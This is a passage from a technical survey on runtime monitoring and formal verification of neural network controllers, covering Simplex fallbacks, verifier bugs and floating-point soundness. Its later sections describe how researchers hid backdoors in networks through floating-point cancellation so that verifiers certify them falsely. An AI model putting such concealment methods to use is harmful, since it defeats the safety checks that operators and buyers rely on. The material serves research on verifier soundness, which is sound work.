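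The monitor has no access to the controller, only to limits on its actions. For the vehicle, suppose that B(p) = p, the network updates the speed continuously, and the monitor's only information is that the speed lies between 0 and 1.5 metres per second. With a look-ahead of 1.4 seconds, the region at 3 metres is [0.9, 3], which excludes the boundary p = 0, so the check ends immediately. At 1.75 metres the region is [−0.35, 1.75], so the monitor has to check the boundary. The network would set a speed of 0 there, but the monitor has to allow for a speed of 1.5, which would take B below zero, so it raises a false alarm.

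For the satellite, they first ran an existing verifier, SEEV, on four versions of B and then monitored 323 runs from random starting states:

| Size of B | SEEV, before deployment | Warnings, looking 4 s ahead | Warnings, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

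The published counts of runs without a warning are identical for the two larger networks, and the counts for the 8-layer network don't add up to 323 at the longer horizons. This looks like a copying error and probably doesn't affect the warnings.

The monitor was most useful for the 8-layer network, where it found violations of the conditions while SEEV found nothing in two hours. SEEV needed only six seconds for the 16-layer network, so there was little reason to wait for a warning in flight. In both cases, a warning means only that B is invalid, and the satellite may still fly safely.

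The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the theorem requires every check to finish on time, and an average can't establish that. Checks take longest when the region touches many pieces of the boundary, which is when a late result would be most dangerous.

### Running a reachability tool every 0.2 seconds

A monitor with access to the network can predict what the network will do instead of allowing for every permitted action. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried this with POLAR-Express, a reachability tool for neural network controllers that uses Taylor models with symbolic remainders. They simulated a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, which had to turn left inside 5-metre walls.

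The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. It took the robot's position and heading as input and set the robot's forward and turning speeds. Yang and colleagues trained it on 100 expert demonstrations without obstacles and then put random obstacles in the robot's way. The network could not steer around the obstacles because they were not among its inputs.

Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computed the set of states the robot could reach under the network's control. If the set overlapped an obstacle, a fallback controller took over and drove the robot counterclockwise around the obstacle at a fixed distance. The tool kept analysing the network and handed control back once the network's predicted path was clear.

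Whether the analysis finished in time depended mainly on the number of prediction steps and the degree of the Taylor polynomials. With 10 steps, degrees up to 3 took less than 0.2 seconds on average. With 15 steps at the default degree of 2, the analysis took 0.26 seconds, which is already too long, and more steps take longer still. The more steps the tool predicted, the more time the robot also spent under the fallback controller:

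| Prediction steps | Time under the fallback controller | Share of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.97 s | 27.0% |
| 15 | 22.37 s | 27.9% |
| 20 | 25.19 s | 30.6% |
| 30 | 28.99 s | 32.5% |

These shares imply that the whole trip took about 78 seconds with 10 steps and 89 seconds with 30. Predicting further ahead detects obstacles sooner, but it also gives approximation errors more steps to accumulate, so some of the extra switches were probably unnecessary.

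Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of run-time verification is feasible for the Turtlebot. The evidence supports this for a small network and a slow robot, with the tool running on a laptop. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves less than 5 centimetres between checks, while a car at 20 metres per second would move 4 metres.

### Analyses that can stop at any time

A verifier with a strict deadline is easier to build if it always has a usable answer ready. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) used such a method on drones (*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*). It first computes a coarse over-approximation of the reachable set with large time steps. While time remains, it halves the steps and computes a tighter set. Every version is an over-approximation, so the drone can use the latest one when time runs out. In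 one example, the sets of two drones overlapped after 1 millisecond of computation but not after 50. Too little computing time caused a false alarm, but could not cause a missed collision as long as the motion model was right.

Phillips and colleagues flew their drones outdoors 140 times, including six flights with a swarm of eight. Each drone carried a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and sent its reachable set to the others by radio. Verifying the next 4 seconds took 500–520 milliseconds on average, of which the radio broadcast took 300–500. If a new check starts as soon as the last one ends, about one second of the 4 has passed before the next result arrives, which leaves about 3 seconds to react. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* had reported an average of less than 30 milliseconds in 2019 for a similar exchange between quadcopters. Timings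 from one set-up therefore don't carry over to another, and the radio broadcast can take longer than the computation.

The drones' prediction used a simple motion model and did not analyse a neural network. A monitor can do the same for a learned controller. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) applied real-time reachability to a one-tenth-scale racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Their monitor takes the action the controller has just chosen and computes the set of positions the car could reach with it over a short horizon. If that set touches an obstacle or the reachable set of another car, a safety controller takes over.

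This analysis doesn't depend on the network's size, so it also works for networks too large to verify. However, the monitor can't predict the network's later actions. It also assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, so if that car suddenly swerves, it may be outside the predicted set.

### A true alarm can come too late

In all of these designs, something else has to take over after an alarm. Suppose a heavier vehicle drives towards the wall at 1.2 metres per second and can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.2²/(2·0.5) = 1.44 metres to stop.

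A monitor that looks one second ahead classifies the vehicle as safe when it is 1.3 metres from the wall, because it will still be 0.1 metres away a second later. At the next reading, 0.2 seconds later, the vehicle is 1.06 metres away and the monitor raises the alarm. Both verdicts are correct, assuming the network keeps the speed constant, but the alarm comes too late to prevent a collision, even with maximum braking.

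One remedy is to look ahead for as long as the vehicle needs to stop, which is 2.4 seconds. At constant speed the vehicle would travel 2.88 metres in that time, so the alarm comes twice as far from the wall as necessary. Another is to check whether the vehicle could still brake in time after one more control cycle. The next 0.2 seconds take 0.24 metres, so the limit is 0.24 + 1.44 = 1.68 metres. Leaving aside the time for the computation itself, the three rules compare as follows:

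| Rule | Brakes once the distance is below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No collision within 1 s | 1.2 m | hits the wall |
| No collision within 2.4 s | 2.88 m | stops more than a metre early |
| Braking still works after the next 0.2 s | 1.68 m | stops within 0.24 m of the wall |

The second rule assumes that the fallback's own motion stays within the region the monitor has checked. Henzinger and colleagues allow for every permitted action, so their region includes the fallback's motion if the fallback respects the same limits. If the fallback can also stop the system within h seconds, the system comes to rest inside a region the monitor has already verified. POLAR-Express predicted only what the Turtlebot's network would do, so a clear result did not show that the fallback controller's path was safe.

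Some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, cannot stop safely. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a fallback may react too late if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region when the alarm comes.

### The Simplex architecture

The third rule in the table is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha and colleagues proposed for running untrusted controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one runs. Musau and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident.

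The alarm comes in time if the fallback controller, starting from the current state, will keep the system safe from then on. Such a state is *recoverable*. For the heavier vehicle, the recoverable states are those where p is at least v². The monitor lets the network act for another cycle only if every state the system can enter during that cycle is safe and recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

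If the system starts in a recoverable state, it then stays safe by the same induction as for a control envelope, with the recoverable states as the invariant. The induction requires a proof that the fallback works from every state the monitor treats as recoverable, and a monitor that accounts for the delay between reading the state and switching to the fallback.

The Turtlebot study has no such proof. Yang and colleagues assume that their fallback controller always steers the robot safely around the obstacle to a point where the network can resume control. They acknowledge that it could instead lead the robot into states from which the network cannot recover. Their simulations demonstrate the switching but don't establish that the combined system is safe.

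The opposite mistake is to switch too readily. A monitor that always chooses the fallback is perfectly safe, as Musau and colleagues note, but it makes the network pointless. Engineers also have to design the switching rule for each use case, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

Switching cautiously to a fallback controller can reduce performance. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a reinforcement-learning controller steers a robot along a path. Switching kept the robot within 0.9 metres of the path, as intended, but lowered its average speed. To prevent rapid switching back and forth, the design kept the fallback in control for a minimum time, in one case 12.45 seconds. A larger set of states known to be recoverable would have let the learned controller drive for longer.

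### A fallback that nobody has verified

Proving in advance that the fallback is safe can be as hard as verifying the network, especially if the fallback is itself a neural network or an optimiser. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation.

For the heavier vehicle, such a check could work as follows. Before each cycle, the fallback proposes a complete plan for what to do after the network's next action, such as "brake fully until standstill". The monitor computes where the action and the plan would take the vehicle. If the vehicle would stop clear of the wall, the network may act and the monitor stores the plan. If not, the vehicle carries out the last plan that passed. A poor fallback makes the vehicle stop more often than necessary, but it can't cause a collision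 if the plant model is right, because the vehicle only follows plans that have passed the check.

Mehmood and colleagues prove their architecture safe and apply it to groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks. The architecture prevents collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural controller after the switch, while the system operates, to make it safer. A separate rule determines when the controller may take over again. The examples include a rover in a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

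### Repairing a network from its alarms

Alarms are also useful before deployment, because each one identifies a state where the controller or its certificate needs work. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) use alarms as training data in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*. They assume that developers can run the plant, for example in a simulator, but can't use formal verification because they don't have its equations.

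They run the system from many random starting states, collect the states where the monitor raised an alarm, and retrain the controller and the barrier function B on them. They compare three monitors:

- The baseline raises an alarm only when the system is in an unsafe state.
- CertPM also raises one when B becomes negative or falls too fast. It estimates the rate of change from two successive readings.
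- PredPM estimates how soon these things could happen, given a limit on acceleration, and raises an alarm if the time is below a threshold.

The monitors provide evidence but no guarantees. PredPM, for instance, uses gradient descent to search for the quickest route to a violation. If the search misses that route, PredPM overestimates the time left before a violation, and its warning comes late.

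In the main experiment, a delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 other drones that followed fixed routes. Averaged over 50 further runs, the results were:

| Monitor used for repair | Alarm states collected | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time when B meets its rate condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Baseline | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
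| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, fewest alarms | 146 | 99.06% | 100% | 90.11% |
| PredPM, most alarms | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

PredPM collected 146 states and led to a safer controller than the baseline, which collected 878, so the kind of alarm mattered more than the number. A plausible reason is that the baseline collects states where the drone is already too close to another one, after the decisive mistake. The certificate gives an alarm closer to that mistake, when a different action would still have helped.

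In a second experiment, a ship had to avoid 32 others. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, but its barrier function often violated the conditions a barrier function must satisfy. Retraining only the barrier function, first with 15,000 monitored runs and then with another 20,000, greatly reduced the number of violations.

These results don't prove that a repaired controller is safe. The best repaired drone still spent 0.87% of its time in the unsafe set, or about one second of each two-minute run, and its barrier function failed the rate condition more than 9% of the time. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger say that a repaired controller could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. A developer with a plant model could verify the repaired network afterwards,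 but a developer without one would still need a fallback controller in operation.

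## When is a proof wrong about the network that is actually deployed?

A verifier can return "proved" for a controller that later chooses an unsafe action, even if the plant model is exact and the sensors are perfect. The verifier may have a bug, or its rounding may lose digits that affect the result even though its algorithm is correct. The proof may also be correct for the network's mathematical formula, while the program on board computes something slightly different.

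Neither testing nor careful rounding in the verifier makes a proof about the network's formula apply to the deployed program. Testing can uncover bugs, and careful rounding can make the verifier's own arithmetic safe.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, has 24 digits and double precision has 53. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number it can store. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 digits, so double precision rounds it to 2⁵³. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of the operations and on the precision:

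| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 1 |
| Double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 |
| Double precision, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 |
| 64 binary digits, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 1 |

Rounding hardly affects the vehicle's own network. For distances between 1 and 3 metres, the speed in single precision differs from N(p) by less than a ten-millionth of a metre per second. But suppose someone changes the controller to

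v = N(p) + 5·(1 − ReLU(2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³)).

In exact arithmetic the added term is zero, so this is the same function as N, and every proof about N holds for it too. On a processor that uses double precision and adds the 1 first, the added term is 5. A vehicle 3 metres from the wall then sets off at 6.25 metres per second and hits it in less than half a second.

### Bugs in the verifier

Bugs in a verifier are hard to notice on difficult problems. If one verifier returns "proved" and nobody can find a counterexample, there may be no way to tell whether the answer is right. For example, at the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou returned "proved" for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. The organisers later found that these results were unsound.

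In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on problems with known counterexamples. They trained networks to misclassify one planted input per problem but to classify nearby inputs correctly. Many verifiers first search for a counterexample by gradient descent. If that search found the planted input, the verifier would return "falsified" without using the code under test, so the planted input had to escape a strong search of this kind. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, which helps explain why the search missed them.

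The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed false proofs by three verifiers. With one of its splitting methods, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs for all ten unsafe problems on two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages patches of its input. NeuralSAT did the same. Both relied on the bounding library auto_LiRPA, which computed wrong bounds without warning when the patches did not lie side by side. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 problems on three other networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

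VNN-COMP has since adopted this kind of test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every problem has a counterexample, so a "proved" answer probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes another test with known answers, which encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as ReLU networks, much like the construction in the second section. The competition also subtracts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

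Such tests matter more now that AI can write a verifier quickly. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, was written with Claude Code in two months. Another entrant, ACT, has a built-in check that runs the network on sample inputs and looks for values outside the computed bounds, which would reveal a bug. A verifier can pass these tests and still be unsound, because a bug may affect only a type of layer or a range of values that the tests don't include.

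### Rounding inside the verifier

A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer if its implementation does not account for rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on MIPVerify, which translates a network into an optimisation problem and solves it with a general-purpose solver. MIPVerify is complete in exact arithmetic, so it should find a counterexample whenever one exists.

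Zombori and colleagues built a small network in which one neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is 2⁵⁴ or more. The network adds the 1 last and gets the right result. The solver used by the verifier MIPVerify can add the terms in a different order, which users can't easily control, and lose the 1 to rounding. MIPVerify then misses a whole region of inputs that belong to the other class. It returned the wrong answer in every test, across 8,500 parameter combinations and three solvers.

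A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network. Zombori and colleagues therefore spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights, and the attack still nearly always worked. They also used the trick on a network that recognises handwritten digits, hiding a backdoor that anyone could trigger by brightening the top left pixel. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this particular attack, probably because the two large numbers no longer cancel. Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks would still work.

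An attacker doesn't always need to design the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify's results for image classifiers that they had trained to be robust:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that small changes to it never alter the class.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the class.
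3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding makes the deployed network choose another class.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same networks and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The implementation that used the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network contributed to these cases.

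Jia and Rinard argue against fixing this by proving slightly more than necessary, for instance robustness to changes of 0.1 when 0.09999 is enough. The extra margin may be too small, because nobody knows how large the verifier's own error is. In the network of Zombori and colleagues, the error was large enough to hide an entire class.

A verifier can avoid the problem with outward rounding, as described in the fifth section. Loose bounds can also help by accident. CROWN, which over-approximates, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened MNIST images that Jia and Rinard tried, so it produced no false proofs for them. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN returned a false proof.

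### A correct proof about the wrong function

Outward rounding makes a verifier theoretically sound, but Szász and colleagues also ask for practical soundness, which means that the verifier accounts for every output the deployed network can produce. These outputs depend on the *environment*, the hardware and software that determine the precision and order of the operations. The order may vary between runs, because a graphics processor can split a long sum among many threads and add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish.

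For interval analysis, practical soundness depends on whether the order of the deployed network's operations is available to the verifier. If it is, the verifier can perform the same operations in the same order and precision, but round outward. For example, if a lies in [1, 2] and b in [3, 4], the deployed value of a + b lies between the rounded values of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger. The verifier rounds 1 + 3 down and 2 + 4 up, so its interval contains the deployed value. The same argument applies to every later operation.

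If the order is unknown, this argument fails. Suppose the deployed network adds the 1 first and gets 0. The verifier's interval depends on its own order:

| Verifier's order | Interval | Contains the exact value, 1 | Contains the deployed value, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | [1, 1] | yes | no |

Both intervals are theoretically sound, but only the first is practically sound for this deployment. Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help, because with 64 digits even the first order gives [1, 1]. Linear bounds have an additional problem, since their precision comes partly from rearranging the calculation. When the verifier combines the terms for the whole network, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ cancel, regardless of how the onboard processor computes the sum.

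It would be hard for a verifier to cover every possible order of addition. There are more than 34 million ways to add 10 numbers in pairs and about 8 × 10²¹ ways to add 20, and a neuron in a small controller may add 64 or more. The verifier also has to cover a whole set of inputs, and the worst order can differ between inputs. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is therefore much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

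This difficulty applies to tight bounds, and a loose bound for every order is easy to compute. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard bound for adding n numbers one after another:

error ≤ (n − 1)·u/(1 − (n − 1)·u) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. The formula holds if (n − 1)·u is below 1 and no number overflows. It also holds for any other order, because no number takes part in more than n − 1 additions. For 64 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the error in single precision is at most 0.00004. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision the bound is about 4, so a verifier that uses it can't prove the altered vehicle controller safe. That is the right outcome, since some processors would drive the vehicle into the wall.

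Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks that contain this kind of hidden switch. A small part of each network computes a sum whose result depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and that result determines whether the rest of the network behaves normally. One network classified 98.11% of test inputs correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. None of the verifiers was sound on every network.

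These networks were classifiers, not controllers, and the researchers built them to mislead verifiers. The experiment shows that a proof about the formula can't protect a buyer from a supplier who tampers with the network. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such switches, which seems unlikely because they need very large numbers that cancel exactly. In a controller that chooses between separate actions, such as "brake" and "accelerate", a small rounding error can still change the choice when two actions have almost equal scores.

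The organisers of VNN-COMP have the same problem when they check counterexamples. In earlier years they let counterexamples slightly violate the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample now counts against other tools' proofs only if it works without tolerance in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. This makes the decision repeatable, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could still turn out differently on another system.

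### Matching the deployment or removing the rounding

If the deployed network always performs the same operations in the same order, the verifier can follow that order with outward rounding. The resulting proof covers one combination of hardware and software, so a new processor or software update may require a new proof. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only on an ordinary processor (CPU). TorchLean models 32-bit arithmetic precisely but assumes that the real processor matches the model.

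Another solution is to use integers, or fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. Integer addition is exact unless a result is too large to store, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get this benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose distances are multiples of 1/64 metre and all weights are multiples of 1/4. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is the exact sum. If the rounding error is less than half of 1/256, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error.

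In a network with several layers, the outputs of one layer need rounding to a coarser scale before they enter the next. This rounding changes the function, so the verifier has to analyse the rounded network, not the original. Binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, avoid floating-point errors entirely, and sound and complete verifiers exist for them. The weightless controllers from the third section, which run as digital circuits, also avoid floating-point sums. The main disadvantage is that the developer has to choose such a network before training. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers knew much less about training and verifying such networks than about ordinary ones.

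### Verifying the floating-point code

General software verifiers can also, in principle, prove properties of the network as the program computes it, because they already reason about C code and its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems, from single activation functions to complete networks.

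One of their examples is the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but can decrease in single precision. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes the function never decreases and evaluates only the two ends of an interval would compute wrong bounds for the deployed function.

With 15 minutes per problem, the average tool gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%. The results for whole networks were worse:

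| Type of problem | Number of problems | Average share solved correctly | Average share answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | 3% | 0% |

The controllers balance a pole on a cart, fly an aircraft in formation or dock a spacecraft, and each has two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the problems involving these controllers, and the other seven tools solved none. In 121 of the 912 problems, CBMC also reported violations that don't exist. False proofs are more dangerous, and another tool, PeSCo, gave ten of them.

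Software verifiers have bugs too. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, a tool they help develop, on the same problems. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers because of a faulty algorithm unrelated to neural networks. Nobody had noticed the fault until an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 and 2026 versions gave no wrong answers, and the 2025 version gave ten.

Manino and colleagues also translated competition networks, which nobody had designed to mislead, into C and checked whether known counterexamples still caused a violation. At least one did for 206 of 208 properties, so the translation rarely mattered for these properties. However, the check covers only properties already known to be false, and it therefore doesn't show how often a proof about the formula fails for the code.

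### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

A verifier can bound the total rounding error and require a margin larger than that bound, without following every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for a fast method of proving local robustness. Suppose the network's highest score leads a rival score by m at the input x, and this lead can change by at most L per unit of distance. If m > L·ε for every rival, the network chooses the same class for every input within ε of x.

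This test is conservative, because L has to hold everywhere and is usually larger than necessary near x, but rounding errors can still make its result wrong. Murray found counterexamples to the results of a certifier whose code had been formally verified under the assumption that the network computes with exact real numbers. In single precision, the distances in the counterexamples were far too small to matter in practice, but some were large enough to matter with 16-bit numbers, which many developers use to save time and memory.

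Murray's corrected condition is

m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is now the lead that the deployed network computes at x. This computed lead may be too large by up to E₁. At a neighbouring input, the deployed network's lead may be smaller than the exact one by up to E₂. For example, if m = 0.6, L = 2 and ε = 0.2, the margin is 0.2 before rounding, so the certificate is valid if the two errors together stay below 0.2.

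Murray's method bounds the rounding error layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error bound so far by the most that the layer can amplify an error, then adds the layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no intermediate number can overflow, since the error formulas don't hold after an overflow.

In the experiments, certification remained practical for image classifiers. The theory currently covers fully connected ReLU networks and processors that round to the nearest number. With 16-bit floating point, the error bounds are too large to be useful even for fairly small networks. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theorems, but the program that issues the certificates is written in ordinary Python and can still contain bugs.

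A similar error bound could be part of a reachability proof of closed-loop safety, which is a different property from local robustness. Suppose each of the vehicle's speeds is wrong by at most a ten-millionth of a metre per second. After ten seconds, its distance from the wall is wrong by at most two ten-millionths of a metre. A vehicle that starts 1 metre away is then still about a millimetre from the wall, so the proof for ten seconds remains valid. A proof without a time limit would fail, because the distance eventually becomes smaller than the possible error. The vehicle's actual program is more accurate than this bound suggests, because halving a number in binary is normally exact.

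### What a monitor adds

A controller monitor, which checks each action before it takes effect, doesn't need to know how the network computed that action. If the altered vehicle controller chooses 6.25 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, the monitor computes 3 − 6.25 = −3.25 and rejects the speed. The proof had ruled out this speed, but the monitor can still stop the vehicle in time. It works equally well if the mistake comes from a bug in the verifier or from a backdoor:

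| Fault | Proof before deployment | Monitor that checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Bug or rounding in the verifier | may certify an unsafe network | unaffected, unless it shares the faulty code |
| Deployed network differs from its formula | holds only for the formula | checks the deployed network's action |
| Bug or rounding in the monitor | unaffected | may accept an unsafe action |

This protection depends on the monitor reading the command that goes to the motors. If the monitor instead recalculates the speed on a second processor that adds in a different order, it may get 1.25 and accept the command while the motors receive 6.25. On-board reachability tools have a similar weakness. They predict the network's future actions from its formula, so they can return "safe" when the deployed network will act differently from the prediction.

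The monitor's own rounding is easier to control than the network's, because its formula is usually much shorter. Checking p − v ≥ 0 takes one subtraction, and standard floating-point arithmetic always gives the right sign for a single subtraction. For a braking rule with squares and several terms, the computed sign can be wrong when the margin is close to zero. The bound from *TAO* can be used to set the monitor's tolerance. If the monitor adds ten distances in single precision and their absolute values total 1,000 metres, the sum is wrong by at most about half a millimetre, so the monitor can require a margin of a millimetre, plus an allowance for rounding in the distances themselves. Another option is to use the integer intervals of Bohrer and colleagues.

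A monitor still can't confirm local robustness, and rounding makes this harder. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth and found that the network's output fluctuated irregularly, although every ReLU's input stayed on the same side of zero. Testing a few neighbouring inputs during operation is therefore weak evidence about the others. If the order of addition varies between runs, even the same input can produce a different action, so the monitor has to check every action, even in states where it has accepted one before.

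## When does the physical system break the assumptions of the proof?

A proof about a closed loop assumes that the run starts in the verified set, that the plant moves as the model predicts, and that the sensors report the state within a stated error. If one of these assumptions fails, the physical system can crash even if its controller was verified and the onboard processor computes the network's output exactly. A monitor gives early warning only if it checks the assumption that failed.

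### A vehicle that travels too far

Suppose a fault makes the vehicle travel 2.2 times the commanded distance. When the vehicle is 3 metres from the wall, the network sets a speed of 1.25, so the model predicts a distance of 1.75 metres one second later. The vehicle actually travels 2.75 metres and ends up 0.25 metres from the wall. The network then sets a speed of 0.125, but the vehicle travels 0.275 metres. The distance becomes −0.025 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall.

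The proof about the model is still correct, but it describes a vehicle that obeys its commands. Three monitors that read the distance once a second respond differently:

| Monitor | Step 1 | Step 2 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor: p − v ≥ 0 | accepts, margin 1.75 | accepts, margin 0.125 | the network's decision |
| Model monitor: does the next reading fit the model? | warns | finds no further mismatch | the plant model |
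| Safety monitor: p ≥ 0 | no violation | reports the collision | the outcome |

The model monitor here allows for 10% more or less travel than commanded and for sensor errors of up to 10 centimetres. After a reading of 3 metres and a speed of 1.25, the next reading should lie between 1.425 and 2.075 metres, so a reading of 0.25 is far outside the range. In step 2 the vehicle moves so slowly that the monitor cannot distinguish the same fault from sensor error.

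The warning after step 1 comes in time, because a vehicle with this fault still stops when the commanded speed is zero. But if the vehicle starts less than about 2.44 metres from the wall, it crashes within the first second, before the monitor gets another reading. The looser plant monitor of Bohrer and colleagues, which only checks whether enough distance remains for the rest of the control period, does worse. Even with continuous readings, it raises no alarm during the first second, and during the next second it raises one less than a tenth of a second before the collision.

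The faulty sensor from the first section always reads 10 centimetres too far, and none of these monitors would detect it in time. Each reading contains the same error, so the change between readings matches the model exactly. Detecting a constant offset requires a second sensor or a known reference point.

### Testing the plant model against recorded runs

Developers can apply the model monitor's test to recorded runs before deployment. A recording *conforms* to the model if some permitted disturbance and sensor error could have produced it. One recording that doesn't conform refutes the model. Even if every recording conforms, the model may still be wrong, because the next run may include speeds or surfaces that no recording covers.

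A deviation from the model isn't always dangerous, so proving safety for a wider range of plants reduces false alarms. The network never sets a speed above p/2, so the vehicle stays safe even if it travels up to twice the commanded distance. A verifier can prove safety for every ratio of actual to commanded distance from 0 to 2, and the monitor then needs to warn only when the ratio exceeds 2. If the proof covers only a ratio of 1, the monitor has to treat a harmless ratio of 1.5 as a failure.

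*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) gives a method for finding a suitable range. It bounds the difference between a simple plant model and a detailed simulator as a function of the state and the action, then adds this difference to the model. For the faulty vehicle the difference is 1.2·v, so the verifier would have to prove p − 2.2·N(p) ≥ 0. This is false at 1 metre, for example, so the failed proof would expose the problem before deployment. The method relies on a simulator that closely resembles the real system, but in the highway study of Prebet and colleagues the simulator was a source of error.

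### A racing car with verified controllers

*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a proof applies to a real vehicle. The one-tenth-scale car drove through a corridor with right-angle turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. A neural network computed the steering angle from the readings of a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 rays. Because the walls were flat and their positions known, the researchers could write a formula for the distance each ray should measure.

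The verification tool Verisig could handle only about 40 LiDAR rays when proving that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. With 41 rays and the smaller of two networks, it completed the proof for 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting set, and with 61 rays it completed no proofs. Only about a tenth of the computing time went to the network. Most of the rest went to the car and LiDAR models, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the verifier has to follow both cases.

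For the road tests, Ivanov and colleagues used twelve controllers with 21 rays each. Verisig had completed the proof for seven of them. Each controller drove ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified corridor. Adding up the published results for each group gives:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
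| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

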